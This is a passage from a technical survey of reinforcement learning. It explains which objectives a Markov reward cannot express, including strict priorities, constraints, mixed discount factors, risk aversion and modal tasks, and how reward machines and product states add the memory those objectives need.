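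The result resembles a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose each member of a group has a utility function over outcomes, and so does the group as a whole. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. In Bob's case, the outcomes are trajectories and the reward functions take the place of the members. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't carry over directly, because it assumes finitely many outcomes and preferences over all possible lotteries on them. Bob may have infinitely many possible trajectories, and his policies can produce only some of the lotteries, so Skalse and Abate needed a separate proof.

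They also offer an intuition for the failure of max-min that is misleading for objectives defined on expected values, namely that the best choice may depend on how much of each reward Bob has already collected. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) goes through a standard proof that any policy with memory has a stationary counterpart with the same occupancy measure. In each state, the stationary policy takes each action with probability equal to that action's share of the original policy's discounted visits to the state. For example, suppose Bob chooses between a and b at every step, with γ = 0.9. If he alternates, starting with a, he collects 5.26 of R₁ and 4.74 of R₂. Taking a with probability 0.526 at every step gives the same expected values. Bob can therefore reach the max-min optimum by randomising, without remembering what he has collected.

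Memory does matter if Alice cares about the lower of the two totals in each run. Over two undiscounted steps, alternating always gives Bob one unit of each reward. If he tosses a fair coin at each step, half the runs end with two units of one kind and none of the other.

### Strict priorities

When a and b are the only actions, R₁ alone reproduces the lexicographic ranking, because more of R₁ always means less of R₂. No single Markov reward can express the ranking once Bob has a third action, c, with rewards (0, 0). Alice then ranks b above c, and ranks any policy that takes a with positive probability, however small, above b.

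A designer might try rewards of 100 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. These put the three pure policies in the right order. But a policy that takes a with probability 0.001 and c otherwise has a value of only 0.1, which ranks it below b. Raising the reward for a to 10,000 corrects this case, but the same error returns at a probability of 0.00001. Any finite reward for a sets an exchange rate between the two objectives, which a strict priority does not allow.

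Whether this matters depends on how much of the ranking Alice needs. A known environment has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so their values under R₁ have a smallest non-zero difference. With a large enough weight on R₁, that difference outweighs any difference in value under R₂. A single reward can then rank all the deterministic policies correctly and have exactly the right optimal policies. The theorem still rules out a single reward for Alice because she also wants to rank policies that randomise. In an unknown environment, she also can't tell how large the weight must be.

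*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that a strict priority is unavoidable when one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. Bob's preferences then require two numbers, the probability that he stays safe and a measure of how well he does otherwise. The second number matters only when two options are equally safe.

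We can compute both numbers step by step, much like an ordinary return. If a future has safety probability q and second number u, adding a safe step with reward r before it leaves the first number at q and changes the second to q·r + γu. The reward is multiplied by q because a later catastrophe cancels whatever Bob had gained.

Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state in these problems, as long as the discount factors are below 1. They acknowledge that the approach suits only objectives that Alice would never trade off, which may be uncommon in practice. A strict priority would make Bob take an enormous detour to slightly reduce a one-in-a-billion risk of an accident, which few designers want.

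### Constraints

In a constrained problem, Alice wants the policy with the highest value under one reward, but it must also reach given thresholds of value under other rewards. Szepesvári gives the example of a robot that must maintain a certain success rate while running cheaply and smoothly. He argues that constrained problems are often the easiest way to say what we want, and that in general they do not reduce to a single reward.

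A constrained problem cannot always be reduced to a single reward by adding the constraint to the reward with a conversion factor λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier. In the one-choice example, Alice wants as much of R₂ as possible while J₁ stays at or above ½. The combined reward R₂ + λR₁ gives λ for a and 1 for b. If λ is below 1, Bob always takes b and violates the constraint. If λ is above 1, he always takes a and gets nothing from R₂. If λ equals 1, the correct policy is optimal, but so is every other policy, including "always b".

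Szepesvári calls this the scalarization fallacy. Even with the ideal multiplier, the combined reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained problem may have no deterministic solution. In this example, "always a" is the only deterministic policy that meets the constraint, and it earns 0 from R₂, while the coin toss earns ½. This failure is stronger than the one for strict priorities, because Alice can't make the right policy the only optimal one.

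His second example has two states, left and right. In the right state Bob can only stay, which pays 1 under both rewards. In the left state he can stay for nothing, or move right, which pays 1 under the main reward and −1 under the constrained one. Only the first step counts (γ = 0), and the expected constrained reward must be at least 0. Let β be the probability that Bob starts on the left. If he moves right with probability q when he starts there, the constraint is

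(1 − β) − βq ≥ 0

Bob can move with probability up to ⅔ when β = 0.6, but only up to ¼ when β = 0.8. The best behaviour in the left state therefore depends on how likely he was to start somewhere else, because good luck in the right state offsets violations in the left one. An ordinary reward never has this effect, because it always has at least one stationary policy that is optimal from every start.

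If Bob may randomise, one linear program over occupancy measures solves the constrained problem. But a designer might not allow this, since a customer or a regulator may want a better explanation for a decision than chance. The problem is then much harder, and Szepesvári goes through a proof that deciding whether any deterministic stationary policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard. The proof encodes the puzzle of finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. Bob's states are the towns, and he earns 1 each time he leaves his home town. With N towns, two constraints force his value to be exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ), which happens only if he returns home every N steps. A deterministic policy can't visit another town twice before it gets back, so those N steps must include every town once.

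### Objectives with different discount factors

Theorem 1 assumes that all the objectives have the same discount factor. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that without this assumption, a Markov reward can fail to express even a simple sum of the objectives.

In his example about procrastination, there is only one state, and Bob either works or plays at every step. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 under an objective with a discount factor of 0.5, because the pleasure is mostly immediate. Working gives a reward of 0.3 under an objective with a discount factor of 0.9. Alice adds the two returns. Playing forever is then worth 1.00, and working forever is worth 3.00. The best plan is to play once and then work forever, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20. Playing twice before working forever is worth 3.18.

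So Bob plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But if he recalculates the returns each day, he makes the same choice every time and plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

To follow the original plan, Bob has to keep using the first day's weights, which are 0.5ᵗ for a unit of play at time t and 0.9ᵗ for a unit of work.

| Time t | Weight of play | Weight of work | Play relative to work | Play now | Work now |
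|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.59 | 0.053 | 0.016 | 0.177 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.349 | 0.003 | 0.0005 | 0.105 |

Play is the better choice at time 0, and work is better from time 1 onwards. But with only one state, a Markov reward function gives play the same reward at every step, so if play is the better choice once, it is always the better choice.

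Pitis's general theorem shows that no Markov combination of objectives can meet all of the following conditions. Each objective's preferences, and the combined preferences, must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They must also be dynamically consistent, which means that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match the preferences held tomorrow. If two prospects rank equally under every objective, they must rank equally under the combination. Every objective must be able to affect the combined preferences, and the method of combination must work for any set of individual preferences, including ones with different discount factors.

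The main step of the proof uses Harsanyi's theorem, by which the combined value is a weighted sum of the individual values. If two plans are equally good for play but not for work, the combined preference between them comes entirely from work. Delaying both plans by one step, with the same action first, multiplies the difference in their work value by 0.9. The delay must also multiply the difference in their combined value by the combined discount factor, so that factor must be 0.9. The same argument with two plans that are equally good for work but not for play shows that it must be 0.5.

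If the objectives share a discount factor, this conflict disappears and a weighted sum works. Otherwise, Pitis proposes adding a weight for each objective to the state. With an overall discount factor of 0.9, the weight for work stays at 1 and the weight for play is multiplied by 5/9 at each step. The reward for playing is then 0.5 at the first step, 0.28 at the second and 0.15 at the third, while the reward for working stays at 0.3. Bob plays once and then works, and his return is 3.20 as planned. In this example, the weights depend only on the number of steps so far. If the discount factors vary with the state and action, the weights depend on the path Bob took.

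The most debatable condition is dynamic consistency, because it means the initial preferences determine all later decisions. Pitis considers this a strong reason not to apply it over long periods, when people's preferences may change or a new generation may take over. He suggests gradually reducing the influence of earlier weights. Alice could also choose a common discount factor and accept that this changes the task a little. The theorem is therefore most relevant when she wants to respect the difference in time preference.

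### Risk

Suppose one policy always returns 5, and another returns 11 or 0 with equal probability. The second policy has the higher expected return, 5.5, so Bob chooses it, but Alice may prefer the safe one.

Economists usually describe such caution with a concave utility function, for which each additional unit is worth less than the one before. With the square root as the utility, the safe policy is worth √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble ½√11 ≈ 1.66. Another common choice is the exponential utility

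U(c) = −e^(−αc), with α > 0

where a larger α means more caution. With α = 0.2, the safe policy is worth −0.37 and the gamble −0.56. (Skalse and Abate leave out the minus sign in the exponent, which would make higher returns worse. Their result covers both signs, so it is unaffected.)

When the discount factor is at least 0.5, replacing a reward R₁ with another Markov reward R₂ cannot make an agent that maximises expected return risk-averse about the returns of R₁. The return of every trajectory under R₂ would have to equal the utility of its return under R₁. Standard risk-averse utilities, such as the exponential and the logarithm, increase with return, so both rewards would put all trajectories in the same order. Theorem 2 of Skalse and Abate shows that the two returns must then satisfy G₁ = b·G₂ + a, with b positive. Such a change only rescales and shifts the returns, so the agent's attitude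 to risk stays the same.

An example with γ = ½ shows why. Suppose R₁ gives the worst transition a reward of 0, the best a reward of 1, and a third a reward of 0.625. Repeating the third transition forever gives a return of 1.25. So does a run with the best transition at times 0 and 2 and the worst at all other times, since 1 + ¼ = 1.25. R₂ must also give these two runs equal returns, so it must place the third transition's reward 62.5% of the way from the worst to the best. The same argument fixes the reward of every other transition, so R₂ is R₁ rescaled and shifted.

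The argument needs a mixture of the best and worst transitions that matches any given intermediate reward. At γ = ½, the best transition occurs at the times marked by the 1s in a binary expansion (0.625 is 0.101 in binary), and a suitable mixture also always exists for larger γ. Below ½, some intermediate rewards cannot be matched. Skalse and Abate leave open whether their condition on γ is necessary, but the theorem fails for small enough values. With γ = 0.1, a difference of 1 at any step outweighs everything that can happen later, whether the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 3. The two sets of rewards therefore order all trajectories identically, although neither is a rescaled version of the other. This failure matters little in practice, because designers typically set γ to 0.9 or more.

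A more important restriction is that the theorem relies on comparisons between all sequences of states and actions, including those the environment makes impossible. If the environment is a tree, so that Bob can reach each state in only one way, and no rewards follow the ends of the branches, Alice can give the returns any utility she likes. If Bob faces only the choice above, she can replace the final rewards of 11, 5 and 0 with their square roots, and he will choose the safe option.

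This no longer works if Bob can reach the same choice with different amounts already collected. Leave discounting aside and suppose he arrives with either 0 or 20. With 0, the safe option is better, as before. With 20, the safe option is worth √25 = 5 and the gamble is worth ½(√31 + √20) ≈ 5.02, so he should gamble. If the state doesn't record how much he has, no Markov reward can make him play safe with 0 and gamble with 20. Under the exponential utility, the amount already collected makes no difference, but time does if γ is below 1. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, Bob should choose the safe option at time 0 and the gamble at time 20, because by then the discounted stakes are so small that risk aversion barely affects the choice.

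Skalse and Abate argue that the exception for trees is of limited use, because Alice would need to know the environment in detail and her reward would stop working in a different one. Including the whole history in the state would also turn any environment into a tree, but the agent would then have to remember everything that had happened.

The theorem shows that no Markov reward can reproduce a cautious ranking of trajectories. Bowling and colleagues give an example where no Markov reward can lead to the right behaviour either. Bob first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses an action that gives a reward of 0 or 1. Alice scores a policy by its mean return minus 4 times the variance. If Bob always takes 1, the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the score is 0.5. If he takes the opposite of what he first received, his total is always 1 and the variance is 0, so the score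 is 1. When the state doesn't record the first reward, no stationary policy scores more than 0.5. Every Markov reward has a stationary optimal policy, so none can make Bob's best policy the only optimal one. In this example, adding one bit to the state to record the first reward fixes the problem.

### Abilities

An instruction such as "you should always be able to return to where you started" concerns what an agent could do, whereas an ordinary reward depends only on what it does. The agent can obey this instruction without ever going back. Skalse and Abate call tasks modal if they depend on what is possible in the environment. The term comes from philosophy, where categorical facts are about what is actually so, such as the colour of the Eiffel Tower, and modal facts are about what could or must be so, such as the fact that the tower could have been painted differently.

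A modal reward depends on the state, the action and the environment's whole transition function τ. For example, it might give 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent can't get back to the start. Identifying those states requires τ.

By Theorem 3, for any given environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies exactly as the modal reward does. Skalse and Abate call the two rewards contingently equivalent. But no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, which would be robust equivalence, unless the modal reward is vacuous, meaning that one ordinary reward can match every effect its dependence on τ has on the ranking.

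Substituting the known τ into the modal reward proves the first part, because it leaves a function of the state and action alone. The second part follows from the definition of "vacuous". The theorem is therefore of little use without an example of a modal task that is not vacuous. The two buildings in the first section, one with a locking door and one without, provide such an example. Alice can penalise entering the room in one building and reward it in the other, but no single reward works for both buildings.

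As Skalse and Abate point out, writing a separate reward for each environment is laborious, because Alice has to identify and list the states that have a way back herself. She could instead include in the state whether the door locks, and then one ordinary reward would work in both buildings. But she, or a sensor, must already have identified the feature that matters, and the next building may trap the robot in some other way.

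Alice may want to give Bob such instructions even if she only cares about what actually happens. Suppose Bob trains in a simulation where he is less likely to slip off a ledge than in reality. If she tells him to avoid falling, he may learn to walk along the edge. She could instead tell him to avoid places from which he could quickly fall, so that he stays far enough from the edge to be safe even when the simulation is slightly wrong. Instructions of this type are common in research on side effects, which are unnecessary changes that agents make to their surroundings.

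### Learning these tasks anyway

Bob may still be able to learn such tasks, because the theorems only limit what Alice can express with one fixed Markov reward. If a learning algorithm can take the objectives separately, she doesn't have to combine them in advance.

One way to solve constrained problems is to keep adjusting the multiplier. The algorithm raises λ while Bob violates the constraint and lowers it while he has room to spare, and Bob learns from the combined reward as usual. Szepesvári simulated this on a problem like the choice between a and b. When the multiplier changed faster than the policy, the policy settled at the correct probability of ½, with some oscillation. When he reversed the speeds, which he says is usual in the literature, the policy kept swinging between the two pure actions. He added that he had not seen a complete analysis of the method. Brantley, Dudík and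 colleagues, in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, propose an algorithm with theoretical guarantees for constrained problems in environments small enough to list every state.

Skalse and Abate suggest a similar method for any objective that is a smooth function U of the values J₁ to Jₖ. Max-min has a sharp corner where the lowest objective changes, but a smooth approximation can replace it. Bob then improves his policy in small steps along the gradient of U, which is

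∇U = (∂U/∂J₁) ∇J₁ + … + (∂U/∂Jₖ) ∇Jₖ

At each step this is the gradient for an ordinary weighted sum of rewards, but the weights change with the policy. If Bob takes a too often, the weight on R₂ increases and moves his policy back towards b, which no fixed set of weights would do.

In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) study goals that are convex functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state. These include constrained problems and imitation of a demonstrator. They prove that no stationary reward can express this class in general, then reformulate each problem as a game in which a second player keeps changing the reward. The title is consistent with the impossibility results because "reward" here means a sequence of rewards that responds to what the agent does.

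*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) introduces algorithms for objectives with strict priorities. They include both main types, those that estimate the value of each action and those that adjust the policy directly.

Modal tasks are the least developed. Skalse and Abate only sketch a method and leave its implementation and testing to others. While learning his main task, Bob also learns to estimate how well he could do at some other task if he tried. If the aim is to preserve his ability to return to the starting state, the other task gives a reward of 1 for entering it, with a discount factor close to 1. The optimal value V of this other task is 0 exactly in the states he can't return from. The modal reward is the main reward multiplied by tanh(V), which is 0 when V is 0 and approaches 1 as V grows, so Bob gets no reward for moving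 to a state he can't return from.

To keep Bob from getting close to unsafe states, Alice subtracts the value of the other task from the main reward. That task gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state and has a discount factor of 0.7. If Bob could enter the unsafe state only once, the penalty would be 1 when he is one step away, 0.24 at five steps and 0.04 at ten.

The formula for returning works only if the main reward is never negative. If Bob loses 1 for every step until he finishes a job, moving to a place with no way back turns that loss into 0, so he has a reason to get stuck.

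## How a reward machine works

Several of the earlier failures disappeared once the state held one more bit, such as whether the robot had already been in the lab or whether Bob's first reward was 0 or 1. Each time, somebody had to identify that bit and add it to the environment's states. With a reward machine, the designer leaves the environment unchanged and puts the memory into the objective.

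Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Sheila McIlraith introduced reward machines in 2018, mainly to speed up learning. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that somebody has to program every reward function, so there is little reason to hide its code from the agent. The paper, published in a journal in 2022, also simplifies the original definition.

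Work on history-dependent rewards predates reward machines. In 1996, Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove expressed rewards that depend on the past in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. They then enlarged the state so that the rewards became Markov. In much of the later work, the designer writes a sequence of subgoals or a logical formula, and a program generates the reward from it. With a reward machine, the designer defines the rewards directly, which makes it easier to reward different behaviours to different degrees.

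### The parts of the machine

A reward machine has a finite set U of machine states, including a start state u₀. It can also have terminal states, which end the task. At each environment step, the machine takes in some events, outputs a reward, and either moves to another state or stays in the same one.

The designer chooses the event names, such as "coffee" and "office", and supplies a labelling function L that takes the latest transition (s, a, s′) and returns the set of events that just occurred. The set may be empty or contain several events. Toro Icarte and colleagues use eight event names in their main example, an office laid out as a grid, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets.

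The state-transition function δᵤ gives the next machine state, based on the current one and the events:

u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′))

The reward function δᵣ attaches an ordinary Markov reward function to each machine state. The reward for the step is

r = δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′)

where u is the machine state before the step. L looks only at the latest transition, so the earlier past can affect the reward only through u.

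A reward machine with one state applies the same Markov reward function at every step, so every Markov reward is a one-state reward machine. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines ordinary rewards this way. Two states are enough to reward the robot for only its first visit to the lab. In the start state, the machine gives a reward of 1 for entering the lab, and that event moves it to a second state, where it gives no reward.

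In a simple reward machine, the reward is a number that depends only on the machine state and the events. Such a machine is easy to draw as a diagram, with an arrow for each change of state, labeled with its reward. It is a special case of the general definition, because the designer can always write a Markov reward function that maps the events of a transition to the number on the arrow.

### Coffee in a corridor

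A corridor has three cells, with coffee in the left cell and an office in the right. Bob starts in the middle cell. He can move left or right, his moves always succeed, and moving into an end wall leaves him where he is. He picks up coffee whenever he enters the left cell. Alice wants him to bring coffee to the office, so she plans to give him a reward of 1 when he first arrives there with it. The task then ends. The discount factor is 0.9.

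The environment's states are the three cells. From the middle cell, Bob has to go left to fetch the coffee and right to deliver it. A deterministic stationary policy assigns only one action to that cell, so Bob either never reaches the office or never gets any coffee. All eight deterministic stationary policies therefore earn 0.

A different Markov reward on the cells does not help, because every such reward makes some deterministic stationary policy optimal, and no such policy delivers coffee. For example, if Alice gives Bob a reward of 1 each time he arrives at the coffee, he can walk back and forth between the left and middle cells for a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26.

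A reward machine with two ordinary states and one terminal state expresses the task. The labelling function returns "coffee" when Bob enters the left cell, "office" when he enters the right cell, and no event when he enters the middle cell. Bob has no coffee in the start state u₀ and has some in u₁.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee) | none | u₀ | 0 |
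| u₀ | office | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | office | end | 1 |

The event "office" appears twice with different rewards. Walking from the middle cell into the office is the same transition both times, so a Markov reward function would have to give it the same reward.

If Bob can see the machine state, he can go left in the middle cell when the state is u₀ and right when it is u₁. His run then looks like this.

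| Time | Cell | Machine state | Action | Event | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | middle | u₀ | left | coffee | 0 |
| 1 | left | u₁ | right | none | 0 |
| 2 | middle | u₁ | right | office | 1 |

The only reward comes at time 2, so the return is 0.9² = 0.81. No policy can do better, since Bob needs at least three steps to fetch the coffee and deliver it.

Alice can reuse the machine in other buildings, as long as somebody marks where the coffee and the office are. If the coffee is two cells left of the start and the office is two cells right, she changes the labelling function and keeps the table. Bob then needs two steps left and four steps right, for a return of 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Alur and colleagues define a basic reward machine, which takes the environment's states as input and so works only with that set of states, and an "abstract" reward machine, which takes only labels.

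Toro Icarte and colleagues add a safety condition to the same task. Their office contains decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. The designer adds an event for stepping on a decoration and, from each machine state, an arrow to a terminal state with a reward of 0. She doesn't have to list all 256 sets of events, because she can label an arrow with a logical formula. For example, the arrow with a reward of 1 applies whenever "office and not decoration" is true.

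### The product state

Bob's policy in the corridor is stationary again if we define the state as the pair (s, u) of cell and machine state, called a product state. Only four of the six pairs can occur before the task ends, because Bob always has coffee in the left cell and the task ends as soon as he brings coffee into the right one.

| Product state | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| middle, no coffee | left | 0.81 |
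| right, no coffee | left | 0.73 |
| left, has coffee | right | 0.9 |
| middle, has coffee | right | 1 |

For these pairs to work as ordinary states, both the reward and the chance of each next state must depend only on the current pair and the action. The reward meets this condition by definition, because it is δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′), and u is now part of the state. For the transitions, let p(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the environment moves to s′. The probability of the next pair is then

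p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

The probability of moving to s′ does not depend on how Bob reached s. Once s′ is known, the labelling function determines the events, and these move the machine from u to u′, so the machine adds no randomness. Suppose Bob's moves out of the middle cell fail one time in five. If he has coffee there and goes right, he delivers it with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays in the same product state, however long he took to fetch the coffee.

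Toro Icarte and colleagues state that a policy on product states earns the same expected return whether we run it in the product or in the original environment with the machine attached. In the original environment, the policy is history-dependent, but it uses the history only to work out the machine state u.

The results for ordinary Markov decision processes therefore apply to the product. Some deterministic stationary policy on product states is optimal, so Bob needs to remember only u. Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy if Bob keeps trying every action in every product state, and the program only has to track u as well as s. Toro Icarte and colleagues also designed algorithms that use the machine's structure to learn faster, for example by calculating after each step the reward Bob would have received in every other machine state.

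Value is again a dot product, with one entry for each transition between product states. If Alice has decided what the machine should remember, only the rewards are unknown, and the linear program for policy orderings can search for them as before, though it can't be used to choose what the machine remembers.

Combining the machine's states with the environment's states makes the state space larger. A grid with 25 cells and a machine with four states make up to 100 product states, and a learner that treats them as unrelated has to learn about each cell four times.

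### XOR with one remembered action

In the two-state XOR task, Bob alternates between s₀ and s₁, and Alice accepts only the two policies that take different actions in the two states. No Markov reward can make exactly these two policies optimal.

A two-state machine is enough to fix this. It is in u₁ if Bob's last action was a₁ and in u₂ if it was a₂. The labelling function can output the action because the action is part of the transition. In s₁, the machine gives a reward of 1 if Bob's action differs from his previous one, and in s₀ it always gives 0. Either machine state can be the start state because Bob takes his first action in s₀, where the reward is always 0.

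Under π₁₂, Bob takes a₁ and then a₂, over and over. He earns 1 at times 1, 3, 5 and so on, for a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 4.74. Under π₂₁ he earns the same. Under π₁₁ and π₂₂ he never changes his action, so he earns 0.

The two acceptable policies now have a total value of 9.47, and the two rejected ones a total of 0. Under a Markov reward the two totals are always equal, because taking a₂ in s₁ has to be worth the same whatever Bob did in s₀. In the product, taking a₂ in s₁ after a₁ is a different transition from taking it after a₂, so the two can have different rewards.

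Abel and colleagues compare only the four stationary policies on the original states, and by that standard this fully fixes the problem. But if Bob sees the machine state, he has more policies to choose from. He could take a₁ then a₂ in one round and a₂ then a₁ in the next, and still earn 4.74. Alice may not mind, but if she wants him to stick to one order, the machine should store his first action instead of his latest one.

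That version has three states. In the start state, every action gives a reward of 0. If Bob's first action is a₁, the machine moves permanently to a state that gives a reward of 1 for a₁ in s₀ and for a₂ in s₁. If his first action is a₂, the machine moves permanently to a state that gives a reward of 1 for the opposite choices. Each acceptable policy then receives 1 at every step after the first, for a total of 9, and each rejected policy receives a total of 4.26. Any other behaviour misses at least one reward. Each of the two later machine states contains the trivial Markov reward for a single policy, and Bob's first action determines which one applies.

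The same design works for the robot that must circle a block in either direction. The machine records the direction of the robot's first step and then gives a reward of 1 for every further step in that direction. On the smallest grid, a stationary policy on the coordinates is then optimal only if the robot keeps its direction through all eight cells. That leaves the two policies Alice wanted, instead of the 256 or more that would be optimal under a Markov reward.

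### Policies that no memory can separate

In the grid-world task "always move the same direction", Alice accepts only the four policies that choose one direction in every cell. A reward machine can again record the first direction and give a reward of 1 for each later move in that direction. Bob's total reward is 9 if he never changes direction and less if he does.

However, this does not express Alice's list. If Bob always starts in the same cell and his moves succeed, the unlisted policy that goes left along his starting row and up everywhere else still ties with "always left".

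More memory would not help, because the two policies lead to the same run, and a reward machine, like any history-dependent reward, depends only on what happens in the run. If two policies give every run the same probability, they have the same value under every reward. For the same reason, a reward machine cannot express Alice's preference for π₂₁ over π₂₂ in the two-state example, where Bob never reaches the state in which the two policies differ.

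Random starts don't solve the problem, even though Bob then visits every cell. The reason is similar to the XOR proof. Suppose one mixed policy goes left in the top row and right in every other row, and a second does the reverse. Under either policy, Bob stays in the row where he starts and keeps moving the same way. From any given starting cell, one mixed policy produces the same run as "always left" and the other produces the same run as "always right". Averaged over the starting cells, the values of the two mixed policies therefore add up to the same total as the values of "always left" and "always right", however much of the history the reward uses. So any reward that makes the policies on Alice's list optimal also makes the mixed ones optimal.

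The machine expresses the behaviour the instruction describes, which is that Bob should not change direction during a run. Alice's list of policies also requires Bob to go the same way whichever cell he starts in, and no single run shows whether he would. She could reward that only by letting the memory carry over from one run to the next, which turns the series of runs into one long run. For most purposes, the behaviour the machine expresses is probably what she wanted, so the remaining failure is more a problem with using lists of policies to state tasks than with reward machines.

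### Who holds the memory

Along with their impossibility results, Abel and colleagues asked whether a history-dependent reward would also force the state space to change. With a reward machine, Alice can define the reward without changing the environment's states, but Bob may need to add the machine's state to the environment's state, as the product does, to act well and to learn with standard methods.

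Abel and colleagues returned to such rewards in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (2022). Bowling and colleagues note that this paper fixes the XOR task by adding extra state. If extra state records something about the past, its update rule does the same job as δᵤ, combining the old memory with the latest step to produce the new one. The reward is then an ordinary Markov reward on the enlarged state, as it is in the product.

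Adding state to the environment and using a reward machine are therefore nearly equivalent when Bob can see the machine's state. A reward machine is more specific, because it has finitely many states and a designer can read its event names and arrows. Extra state could in principle also be a running total or any other summary of the past. The approaches differ more when Alice runs the reward machine out of Bob's sight and sends him only the rewards, because Bob can normally use extra state in the environment to choose his actions.

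Whether this matters depends on the task. In the XOR task, both acceptable policies are stationary on the original states. Alice needs the memory to work out the payments, but Bob doesn't need it to follow either policy, so the four policies keep their values of 4.74 and 0 even if the machine is hidden. But learning becomes harder. While Bob still chooses at random in s₀, both actions in s₁ pay ½ on average, and he can't tell from what he sees why the same action sometimes pays 1 and sometimes 0.

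In the corridor, hiding the machine also lowers the best return Bob can achieve if he acts on the current cell alone. Every deterministic policy still earns 0. His best option is to toss a fair coin each time he is in the middle cell, and to come straight back from either end. Let v be his expected return from the middle cell once he has coffee. Half the time he delivers it at once, and half the time he is back in the middle two steps later, so

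v = ½ + ½ × 0.81 v

which gives v = 0.84. Before he has coffee, half of his trips fetch it and the other half are wasted. His expected return w is then

w = ½ × 0.81 v + ½ × 0.81 w

so w = 0.57, compared with 0.81 when he can see the machine state.

If Alice gives Bob the table and the labelling function, he can run the machine himself without losing any information. Otherwise he needs a memory of his own, such as a recurrent neural network, to carry information from step to step. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) compared five networks with memory and one without. In one test, the agent must find an invisible path by trial and error, and each wrong step sends it back, so it has to remember which steps were safe. When the agent received a small reward for every step of progress along the path,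 the networks with memory succeeded in 26% to 75% of attempts. Even with this reward, the network without memory succeeded in only 5%.

Bob may also be unable to see part of the environment, and then a machine that gives every reward correctly can still have too few states. Suppose a light in the corridor shows, only at time 0, whether the office door is locked that day. Bob's cell and the coffee machine's two states still determine the reward for every transition, but they don't predict whether he can get into the office unless the machine's state also records what the light showed. Malegaonkar and colleagues use a stricter condition for such cases, under which a reward machine is "perfect" if the latest observation, the machine state and the action predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history would. *Enabling Markovian Representations under Imperfect Information*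 (2022) includes a counterexample in which methods for fully visible environments, applied unchanged, no longer guarantee optimal behaviour.

Bob can sometimes learn the reward machine from experience. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) infers one from data without needing a list of events, and so turns a history-dependent reward into an equivalent Markov one. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) trains a neural network to recognise events in raw observations, including images, while it learns the machine's transitions and rewards. Bob then chooses actions using the current observation and a probability for each machine state.

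Dewidar and Umili tested this on navigation tasks in which the agent had to visit several items, some of them in a set order. Their agent generally collected more reward than agents with recurrent networks, most clearly in tasks that included items to avoid. They ran each task only five times per method and gave the program the true number of event types, which a designer often wouldn't know. Both methods also learn from rewards that somebody already computes correctly. They can help Bob reconstruct the memory behind Alice's reward, but Alice still has to decide what that reward should depend on.

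## Which histories a finite machine can tell apart

The corridor, XOR and lap tasks each needed only a few machine states, but some tasks need more memory than any finite machine has. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe this limit by saying that reward machines have the expressive power of regular languages.

### Automata and regular languages

We can treat each set of events that the labelling function can return as one symbol, so a run becomes a string of symbols. In the corridor, let c stand for coffee, o for office and n for a step with no event. Bob's best run is then the string c n o. A language is any set of strings, such as all strings that end with Bob's first delivery.

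A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time. It has finitely many states, including a start state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after the last symbol. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

Regular expressions describe the same class of languages. They build patterns out of single symbols with three operations, which are putting one pattern after another, choosing between patterns, and repeating a pattern any number of times (written with a star). The strings that end with Bob's first delivery match

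(n or o)* c (n or c)* o

which means any number of steps without coffee, then coffee, then any number of steps without the office, then the office.

### The exact condition

An automaton only accepts or rejects, whereas a reward machine outputs a number at every step. To connect the two, think of a reward as a function that takes the string of symbols so far and returns the payment for the latest step. A simple reward machine, whose outputs are fixed numbers, can produce this function if and only if

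1. the function takes finitely many values, and
2. for each value, the strings that earn it form a regular language.

Suppose the reward comes from a machine with finitely many states and input symbols, so it has finitely many outputs. For any reward value v, a finite automaton can recognise the strings that produce v by running the machine, storing its latest output, and accepting when that output is v. Those strings therefore form a regular language.

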